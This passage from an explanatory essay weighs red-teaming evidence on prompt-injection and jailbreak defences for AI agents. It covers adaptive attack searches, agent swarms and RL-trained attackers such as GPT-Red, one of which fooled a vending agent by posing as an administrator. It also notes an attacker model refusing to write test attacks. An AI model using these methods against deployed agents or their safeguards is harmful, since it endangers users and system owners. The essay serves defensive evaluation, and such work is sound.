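Fiu's record is better than MELON's by this measure. If each of the 6,000 emails to Fiu had an independent 0.4% chance of success, we would expect 24 leaks. But the people who wrote to Fiu could see almost nothing of what it did with their emails, while these contestants could see what the agent did with each attempt and try again.

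The rates per attempt are also a poor way to judge the defences. Each defended challenge had an undefended version with the same task, and in 17 of the 30 combinations a larger share of attempts succeeded with the defence than without it. PromptGuard, for example, seemed to raise the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9% to 24%. The defences probably didn't make the agents that much easier to trick. Contestants may have practised on one version and then used what worked on the other, or more skilled people may have spent longer on the defended version.

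Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of them, while the contestants as a group broke them all. This comparison favours the contestants, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so restarting it should help. If each run had a 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, two runs would break about 90% of scenarios and four would break about 99%. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are surely harder than others.

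Individual people did about as well as the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. Testing with one strong contestant would therefore have shown more about these defences than averaging everyone's attempts, but it would have missed about a quarter of the breaks.

The advantage people had over automated attackers in 2025 may not have lasted. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from a public human contest now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, while their automated attacker still succeeds.

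### Did the attackers have too much help?

A sceptic can object that real attackers rarely get such good conditions. When Nasr and colleagues searched for ways past the filters, they gave the search each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Some of their reinforcement learning also used the probability that the model assigned to the unwanted output. A commercial service usually wouldn't reveal those scores or probabilities.

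The objection is strongest for systems that outsiders can't query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which discusses programs that watch a network for intruders, cites earlier researchers who found no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever used gradients to evade one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers a similar objection by saying that an attacker can make random changes and keep the best. This is the same loop with less information, but the attacker still needs the real system or a copy to try the changes on.

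Nasr and colleagues make the usual assumption in cryptography that only the key is secret, which goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's work on military ciphers in 1883. This is sensible because an owner can replace a stolen key in minutes, but a defence whose design leaks may take months to replace. They also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing it takes to break. They argue that if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat a defence in 24 hours, nobody should treat that defence like a cipher that no computer could break in a practical amount of time.

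The assumption fits Fiu well because its configuration was public, but it fits less well when a bank runs a secret filter on its own computers, returns no scores and closes accounts that repeatedly set off alarms. Even then, secrecy would be a weak reason for confidence, because the contestants beat every challenge without seeing scores or knowing which defence they faced.

Another objection is that a break may cost more than it is worth. Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave this question open, but their data suggest that the attempts were cheap. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. If each attempt cost 20 cents, 110 attempts would cost $22. Building the search and paying people to run it would cost far more, but an attacker can spread that cost over many targets.

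The attacker must also want the result. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and finds that some wouldn't have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. An AgentDojo scenario in which the agent sends a harmless email has the same problem. If the attack succeeds, it shows that an outsider can control the agent, but the damage depends on what else the agent can do.

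The 12 defences only partly represent what companies use. Most came from research papers, but Model Armor is a Google product, and the search broke 90% of scenarios when Model Armor protected Gemini. Companies also combine several defences and watch for repeated attacks. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks got past combined filters too, but they didn't test a company's full security operation.

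Their choice of defences matters more. They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The broken defences mostly depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack, so the results provide little evidence about defences that restrict what the agent can do. However, CaMeL's restrictions also reduce the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, from 58% to 38% in *AttriGuard*'s tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

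*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide when it ran an adaptive AI attacker against nine configurations, in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary program code that inspected each response before the user received it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Irarrázaval could have added such a check to Fiu's outgoing emails, although it would also have to catch encoded copies of the secret.

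A restricted agent still needs adaptive tests, because the attacker can look for weaknesses in the restrictions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving the attacker the exact rules. The attacker could then try to disguise where a piece of text came from, or persuade the user to approve a harmful action.

### When an adaptive attack fails

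An adaptive attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and later tests of the same defences show how much the result depends on the attacker. *AttriGuard* reports that the adapted search succeeded only 25% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with 96% for Nasr and colleagues. Its smaller limit of 200 attempts can't explain most of the gap, because half of Nasr and colleagues' successes on MetaSecAlign came within 37 attempts. The scenarios and other details of the attack also differed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defences on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, yet found success rates of at most 50% against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign.

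*AttriGuard* also presents a defence, which reruns the agent after weakening any instructions in the untrusted text and blocks any actions the agent no longer takes. The search succeeded in only four of 61 cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raising the limit from 200 attempts to 500 didn't add any. All four successes got the agent to visit a website, which it could mistake for part of the user's task. The result is promising, and the attacker knew about the defence. But the developers tested their own defence, as the developers of the 13 image defences had, and the same search did poorly against MetaSecAlign.

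Attacks often fail because they are poorly tuned. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that researchers needed only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers to reach a 100% success rate. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes two tests of image defences that stopped after seven and ten steps, before the attack had finished improving. It also identifies a mistake in four widely used attack libraries, which returned the last image they had tried even if an earlier one had worked, and so reported some successes as failures.

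Some checks can reveal such problems. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attack allowed to change the image without limit should always succeed, since it could replace a cat with a dog. If it fails, the attack is faulty. It is also suspicious if random guessing finds a weakness that a deliberate search missed, or if an attack with less information does better than one with more. Pintor and colleagues automated several checks of this kind, but warn that even when an attack passes them all, a stronger one may still succeed.

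Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, go further by planting a weakness and checking whether the attack can find it. They keep all of the defended classifier except its last layer. Around one image, they pick random points well within the distance an attacker may move it, and others at the very edge. They then train a new last layer to give the two groups different labels. Each of these edge points is now a successful attack, so a good attack should find one. They also try random guessing to make sure the test isn't too easy.

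Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. An attack that passes the test may still be too weak to break the real defence, but if it fails the test, that is a good reason to ignore its failure against the real defence.

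A faulty scoring method can also miss successful attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that scored 0% on every model when a program checked responses for fixed phrases. A different judge put its success rate as high as 43%. For another jailbreak, one judge found a higher success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (40%) than on Claude Haiku (24%), while a second judge found the reverse (36% and 64%). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges with over 6,000 human labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on responses to attacks.

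Inaccurate scores do more harm in an adaptive attack because the attacker learns from them. In the attack on StruQ, which aimed to make the model print a certain phrase, the attacker found that repeating a string many times earned a high score without revealing any real weakness. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. An owner should also read some of the failed attacks, because a judge that misses real successes can steer the search away from attacks that work.

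A failed attack, like an unclaimed prize, is reassuring only if it would probably have succeeded against a weak defence. If the attack would find an existing weakness with probability *w*, and we thought beforehand that there was one with probability *v*, the probability after the failure is

*v*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *vw*)

Suppose *v* is 80%, given the history of such defences. If the attack would find only 20% of weaknesses, its failure lowers the probability to 76%. If it would find 90%, its failure lowers the probability to 29%.

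Irarrázaval could estimate *w* by making 20 copies of Fiu, giving each a different hidden condition under which it reveals the file, and running the attack on all of them. If the attack finds 18 of the 20 conditions, *w* is about 90% for weaknesses of that kind. Real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so the true *w* is probably lower.

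## Test what a stronger automated attacker can do

Irarrázaval could plant weaknesses in copies of Fiu to learn how good one attack is today, but not how good attacks will be once the next AI model comes out. We can at least try to estimate how much better the best unseen human attacker might be, because that person comes from the same range of skill as other people, whereas an automated attacker may fall outside that range.

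### Copies of the best attacker

The most skilled human attackers are rare. If one person in 2,000 can break a system, a criminal has to find and hire that person, who can work on only one target at a time. But anyone with a program that can break it can run 1,000 copies at once. A person may lose interest, but the copies keep trying, and each can read what the others have found. When a better model comes out, the criminal can put it into the same program and improve every copy on the same day.

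Being able to copy an automated attacker also helps the owner. An owner may be unable to find the 100 specialists needed to set a useful upper limit on their success rate, but could run an automated attacker of similar skill 100 times in a weekend. However, those runs are weaker evidence than attempts by 100 independent specialists, because copies of one model tend to miss the same weaknesses.

### A swarm of agents against Gemini

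Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker of this kind and tested it in 100 scenarios. In each one, an AI agent works on a user's task, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker can add text to the result of the agent's last tool call. The attack succeeds if the agent next takes a particular unrelated action, such as recording blood pressure readings, with the right details.

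Eight teams of two agents attack each scenario. Each agent can try 20 texts, so the swarm has up to 320 queries. A text earns partial credit if the target picks the right tool but gets the details wrong. The agents leave notes for their teammates and can look up every team's best attempts.

Kurakin and colleagues ran the swarm on four Gemini models in turn. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted the first 150 queries.

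| Target | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

With the full budget of 320 queries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted its own attacks in only 66 scenarios.

If Google had tested Argon only with the three Flash models, each would have had no successes in 100 scenarios. By the rule of three, that puts the upper limit on each model's success rate at about 3%. Pooling the three tests would have given 300 failures and lowered the limit to 1%. But the stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% when it had more queries. The 3% limit was correct for the same attacker in more scenarios of the same kind, but it didn't apply to a stronger attacker.

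Results from the weaker attackers also did little to predict how far resistance would fall against Argon. Averaged over the study's seven targets, resistance was 42% against both 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, 39% against 3.8 Flash, and 23% against Argon. Someone extrapolating from the first three would have expected little change with the next attacker.

Argon may have had an advantage when attacking itself, if a model is good at guessing what will persuade a copy of it. That can't be the main explanation for its strength, because it also cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 73% to 34%.

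The larger budget helped Argon more than we would expect from repetition alone. Between queries 150 and 320, Argon broke 21 of the 87 scenarios it had not yet broken. Its success rate per query was about three quarters higher than in the first 150 queries, whereas an attacker that learns nothing should slow down as the easy scenarios run out. The counts are small enough that the increase could be chance, but it is consistent with an attacker that was still learning when its budget ran out.

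Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92% when the 3.8 Flash attacker could read Argon's reasoning as well as its actions.

The 34% is not the chance that someone could steal a secret from Gemini, because Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless goals and switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. They chose those goals to test whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source even when following them would do no damage. A model that records a false blood pressure reading might still refuse to send a password file to a stranger.

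They left those defences on in a smaller test of 80 AgentDojo scenarios with malicious goals. A version of their attacker running on the open model GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six scenarios, within 25 queries each. An existing automated attack succeeded in two. The low rates may be due to the defences, the malicious goals or the small budget. The difference of four scenarios could easily be chance.

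Kurakin and colleagues also describe human red-teaming in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena as close to saturation on recent Gemini models, since attacks from that contest now almost never work on them. But these are replays of attacks people wrote for older models, so their low success rate doesn't show what the same people could do with fresh attempts on Argon. An owner who relied on the replays would have thought the problem nearly solved.

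### Training a model to attack

OpenAI has published a more direct comparison between people and an automated attacker. The attacker, GPT-Red, began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned to attack by practicing on other models. In each round, OpenAI's software picks a task, a target model, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or a search result. GPT-Red tries some texts on the target, sees how it responds, and submits the best one. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds and stays within the rules. The target earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. As the targets improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

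OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on scenarios from the Arena, none of which were in its training. *GPT-Red* reports that the model found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people. Some of this advantage came from being able to test attacks on the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it couldn't do this and much better when it could. GPT-Red's training added a further gain. The paper cautions that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

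A test has to be hard enough to reveal such differences. On the easier of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red, so those tasks alone would have made the two look equally strong. On the harder ones, GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then used what it had learned against the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, getting the agent to order a product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. Fiu's contest could not test this kind of attack, in which the attacker first practises on a private copy.

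The successful message contained false information that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator. Someone had tried the same basic idea on Fiu by posing as an "OpenClaw Admin", and failed. The vending agent may have been easier to fool, but the example suggests caution about ruling out an idea because one person's version of it failed.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. None of the Arena's human attacks worked when OpenAI replayed them on the new model. GPT-Red's own success rate in the same kind of scenario fell below 4%, but not to zero, according to *GPT-Red*. GPT-5.6 is clearly more robust than its predecessors, but it was trained against GPT-Red's style of attack, so an attacker with a different style might do better.

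### When automated attacks fail

Other automated attacks do badly on large, recent models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two methods on 80 pairs, each made up of a user's task and an attacker's goal. One method uses gradients to choose strings of text that often look like nonsense. The other searches for attacks by having a language model write and revise them.

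The gradient method succeeded about 24% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while the attacking language model succeeded 45% of the time. The same language model succeeded less than 5% of the time against GPT-5. Strings the gradient method developed on Qwen worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing replacement text at random worked about as well on Qwen as following the gradient.

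These results are good evidence against the worry that an attacker could develop gradient attacks on a small free model and then use them on the best commercial ones. They are weaker evidence that GPT-5 is safe from automated attackers in general. The 5% is an average over repeated runs of each finished attack. The best version of the language-model method broke 30% of the pairs if we count every pair in which at least one attack worked.

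The attacking model also made a large difference. Hofer and colleagues ran the language-model method with GPT-5-mini and with GPT-5 as the attacker. The stronger attacker raised the success rate in every comparison, by a factor of 1.2 to 11.8. The largest increase was for attacks meant to work on many different tasks, where success with GPT-5 as the target rose from 0.4% to 4.7%.

GPT-5-mini often refused to write an attack, and occasionally wrote one that warned the target not to trust it. Refusals and empty answers affected about 47% of its results until Hofer and colleagues reduced the figure to 23% by changing its instructions. An owner should therefore check whether an automated attacker tried to attack before counting its failures.

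The attacker's budget also matters. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes an attacker with a $25 budget that added random text to its injections. It failed in all 50 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all 50 on GPT-5.4. If the GPT-5.4 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 6%. But they covered only ten cases with five queries each, and counting by case raises the limit to 26%. This attacker was hardly more persistent than Fiu's contestants.

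An automated attacker that learns from its attempts can break models that resist a fixed set of attack texts. Kurakin and colleagues write that RL-Hammer, a 2025 method, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that broke GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Such methods need only a signal of whether each attempt worked, so they can train attackers against models whose internals are secret. The attacks they produce tend to be alike, though, so a defender who blocks one may block most of them.

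*Learning to Inject* (2026) presents a similar attacker that succeeded 22% of the time against MetaSecAlign, while fixed-template attacks all failed. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded far more often against the same defence, but the tests also differed in other ways.

### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to predict attack success from how capable the attacker and the target are. They tested over 600 attacker-target pairs with four jailbreak methods that imitate human tactics. Many models refuse to attack others, so the researchers first retrained the attackers to remove these refusals. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

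Their formula uses the log-odds of each score, where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, the gap is

*δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

and the predicted share of harmful requests that succeed within 25 tries is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*kδ* + *b*)))

For the typical target, *k* was 1.73 and *b* was −0.79. The table applies these values to a target that scores 80% and never changes.

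| Attacker's exam score | Gap *δ* | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |

The predicted success rate against this system rises eightfold as better attackers appear, even though its owner hasn't made any mistakes or changed anything. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the release of a much stronger open model is a reason to retest systems already in use. The same formula predicts that people will become less effective against future models, because human ability stays roughly fixed while the targets improve. If so, contests in which human attackers fail will become more common and less informative about the strongest attackers.

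I would not trust the exact percentages for any one system.

The exam measures general knowledge and reasoning, not skill at attacking. Four early Llama models were also much more robust than expected from their scores, probably because of heavy safety training. The formula doesn't account for attackers like GPT-Red, whose training may improve their attacks far more than it improves their exam scores. Still, the curve fitted to one family of open models predicted the results for leading commercial models fairly well.

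### What the Crucible data compare

The largest dataset on people who automate their attacks comes from Crucible, a website where anyone can try to break AI systems built for practice. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. They report a success rate of 69.5% with automation and 47.6% without it.

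These success rates are per campaign, which covers all of one user's attempts at one challenge. The success rate per attempt averaged only 2%. Users used some automation in 347 of roughly 6,600 campaigns, or 5.2%.

It is tempting to conclude that automating an attack raises the chance of success by 22 percentage points, but the comparison can't show this, for several reasons:

- Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, 8 attempts would succeed at least once 15% of the time, and 472 almost always. The number of attempts alone could produce a much larger gap than the one observed.
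- The number of attempts also helped decide which sessions counted as automated. Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions with over 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A short script could therefore pass for a person.
- More than half of the 347 automated campaigns also included manual sessions. These mixed campaigns succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones.
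- Users chose for themselves whether to automate. People who can write such a program may be better attackers anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit. They also had little reason to write one for a challenge they could solve by hand in five minutes, which would hide some of it.

An organiser could isolate the effect of automation by randomly assigning people to work with or without it on the same challenges, with the same limit on attempts. But that limit would leave out part of the threat to a system's owner, because automation also lets attackers try more times. In one session, an automated attacker failed 613 times before succeeding, and few people would have continued that long by hand.

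### What an attack costs now

Repeated attacks used to be expensive because people had to be paid to keep trying. Fiu's $1,000 prize would have covered only ten hours of a professional's work, but it would buy 5,000 automated attempts if each cost 20 cents. At that price, the full 320 queries in one of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios would cost $64. Argon broke about a third of the scenarios, so the average cost per success would be at most about $190.

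Building the attacker can cost far more. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for some of its largest training runs of this type, and uses the model only internally. But the swarm ran on a general-purpose model that nobody had trained specifically for attacks. Users of such a model get much of the attacking skill for the price of the queries, unless the developer's safeguards stop them.

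The UK AI Security Institute has measured this skill in a different kind of attack, breaking into a company network. It reported that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

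By December, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten Zero Energy. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

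The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real break-in would probably be harder and cost more. But at $50 an attempt, even if only one in 20 worked, each success would cost $1,000 on average. Most company networks hold enough of value that a thief would still pay that.

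### How quickly a failure goes out of date

The institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Specialists who test these models misjudged how long it would hold, so an owner should be wary of assuming that last year's failed attacks still mean much. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

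How quickly failed attacks become outdated as evidence depends partly on how far the system was beyond the attackers' abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve attacking real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy tasks, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%, but neither model solved any of the most difficult, "elite" tasks. Sol's failures were therefore a poor guide to how Astra would do on easy tasks, but an accurate one on elite tasks.

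Suppose each new generation of attacking models has a 20% chance of breaking a system that withstood all the earlier ones. The chance that the system survives *k* generations is then 0.8^*k*, which is 41% after four. If a new generation arrives every three months, a system that withstands every attacker in January will more likely than not be broken by the following January. The 20% is illustrative, and the real figure surely varies. Argon withstood three attackers equally well before the fourth broke it in a third of the scenarios.

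Successful attacks go out of date too, because developers train new models to resist them. GPT-Red's early trick of imitating the target's own reasoning worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. An owner who moves to a newer model may therefore be safer than the old results suggest, while one who keeps the old model faces improving attackers without the added resistance.

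Some Fiu contestants had AI models write their emails, and they would have much better models to help them today. Even if Fiu still ran on Opus 4.6, the 6,000 failed attempts against it would mainly be evidence about the attackers and tools of February 2026.

Owners can limit this problem by recording the date of the test, which model attacked and how many queries it had, and by keeping the test ready to rerun. At 20 cents a query, repeating a test with 100 scenarios and 320 queries each would cost at most $6,400. That is a lot for a hobbyist's email assistant, but a company whose agent can move money could afford it whenever a much stronger model comes out.

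## Combine the evidence and state what it supports

An owner who keeps rerunning tests will soon have several kinds of results, perhaps from a public contest, an automated attacker and a hired team of experts. It is better to estimate, for each test, how likely its attackers would have been to fail even if experts could break the defence than to add up all the failed attempts. The biggest test would dominate the total, and it often has the weakest attackers.

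### Likelihood ratios

Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a defence can resist experts, meaning skilled people who know how it works and can spend weeks attacking it. If it can, casual attackers will fail too. If it can't, a crowd of casual attackers might still fail 90% of the time, because most give up before finding the weakness, while a well-informed expert team might fail only 10% of the time.

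The likelihood ratio of a failed test is

chance of this failure if the defence resists experts / chance of this failure if experts can break it

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The crowd's failure has a ratio of 1/0.9, or 1.11, so the probability rises to 1.11/2.11, or 53%. The experts' failure has a ratio of 1/0.1, or 10, so the probability rises to 10/11, or 91%.

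| Who failed | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual crowd | 1.11 | 53% | 22% |
| Well-informed expert team | 10 | 91% | 71% |

The 20% starting point may be more realistic for a defence that relies on a model to recognise attacks, because adaptive attackers have broken so many of those defences. From either starting point, 22 independent casual crowds would have to fail to provide as much evidence as one failure by the expert team. But a single success by the expert team would show that experts can break the defence, however many other people have failed.

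The 90% is a judgement about a contest like Fiu's, with a small prize and almost no feedback. Failure by other crowds deserves more weight. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a contest in November 2026 in which people attacked 24 models, and even the hardest model was broken in 0.3% of attempts. A breakable defence would probably not survive a crowd like that, so if the crowd failed, the ratio would be well above 1.11. Only about a quarter of the 4,508 red-teamers Gray Swan counts have broken anything, so such a crowd is a hard test mainly because of its best members.

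### Tests with the same blind spots

If two expert teams fail, you can multiply their ratios only if, against a breakable defence, one team's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Two ratios of ten would then combine to 100, which would raise a probability of 50% to 99%.

Suppose that in 5% of breakable defences the only weakness is in how the assistant reads web pages, and both teams attack by email alone, so both miss it. If each team fails 10% of the time overall, it must fail against about 5.3% of the other breakable defences. Both teams then fail about 5.3% of the time, not 1%. Their combined ratio is 19 instead of 100, and the probability rises to 95%. Another hundred email teams would hardly change that probability, but one team that attacked through web pages could change it noticeably.

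OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations tried to jailbreak the model with its safeguards in place, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. It would be absurd to multiply four ratios of 10 and get odds of 10,000 to 1 that the system resists experts, because the tests had a lot in common. All four teams used the same kind of testing interface, which showed them the blocking decisions at different stages, and OpenAI judged their findings by the same criteria. OpenAI's own searches, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations, and the outside teams may have tested a version that included them. Even so, a test with different access adds more evidence than another test with the same access.

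Different safeguards can also miss the same attacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that a single failure does less damage. This works best if the safeguards fail on different attacks. For biological topics, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers that check its conversations, to "decorrelate" the two.

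Testing only the complete system can hide the failure of one layer. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full production safeguards refused to help evade the screening meant to prevent biological misuse. But when the testers used an early version with the outer classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused, so anyone who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

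### What developers report

When AI developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it. Many cards now give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. The rate for a single attempt isn't enough, because retrying raises the success rate a lot in some tests and hardly at all in others.

The table includes figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Fiu, as VentureBeat reports them. The last two rows are from OpenAI's card and use 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests. All the figures are for prompt injection.

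| Model and task | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, several kinds of agent task | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, several kinds of agent task | 15 | 8.5% |

Opus 4.6 looks either unbreakable or quite weak, depending on the task. When it operates a screen, repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed, although some scenarios must be much harder to break than others. If every scenario had the same 17.8% chance of being broken on each attempt, attackers would have broken practically all of them long before the 200th. The two success rates at 200 attempts are exactly what we would see if attackers broke 11 of 14 scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them. If the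 test was that small, the apparent benefit of the safeguards comes from three scenarios.

GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in OpenAI's earlier replay, so the 27% here shows that results depend on which attacks the testers choose.

The same card also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%, against OpenAI's automated attacks hidden in outside content. Astra's weakness to prompt injection could therefore be described as 0.21% or 8.5%. Both are correct, but they come from different attacks, and only the 8.5% figure allows for repeated tries.

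Even a rate with a stated number of attempts can be ambiguous. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the model is very robust. If it is the rate per attempt, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

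Developers also report separately on attackers who adapt. Anthropic divides its results into external red-teaming, adaptive attackers on each kind of task, and a live bug bounty. OpenAI tests Astra with attackers that hold a conversation and change their approach after each answer, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. OpenAI did not use these attackers in Astra's training. In separate jailbreak tests on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

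The effort behind a test helps us judge how likely it was to find a weakness. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used 200,000 hours on A100-class graphics processors, equivalent to running 1,000 of them for more than eight days. This estimate counts only the computing for the model under attack. But a large search can repeat the same ideas, so the hours alone don't give us a likelihood ratio.

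Outside tests make it easier to compare developers. In Gray Swan's tests of requests for help with weapons, a single attempt against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures were 1.4% and 2.9%. Because these rates cover only one attempt, they are more informative about casual misuse than about someone who will try a thousand times.

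Newer versions aren't always more robust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in these models and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The models came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. A claim about "Astra" should therefore include the version and which safeguards were on.

### How long experts need

Expert teams tend to break every system they test, so some also report how long it took. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

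These times depend on what the attacker asks for. Davies, who leads that team, says companies have worked hard to block some kinds of dangerous request, but other kinds may take only about ten minutes to get through on the same model. The times also vary between developers, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about five hours for others.

At $100 an hour, six hours of work costs $600, less than the prize for Fiu's secrets. A typical criminal would probably need much longer than the UK AISI team, which has years of practice and its own software, including a program that sends a model thousands of questions. The team may also get unusual access. For one set of tests, OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also let the team switch off individual protections to examine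 the others.

Because the team had such access, its success is less alarming, but a failure would have been more reassuring. If experts with all this help had failed for a month, the likelihood ratio might be 10 or more. A month of failure by an outsider would be weaker evidence.

### From red-team effort to risk

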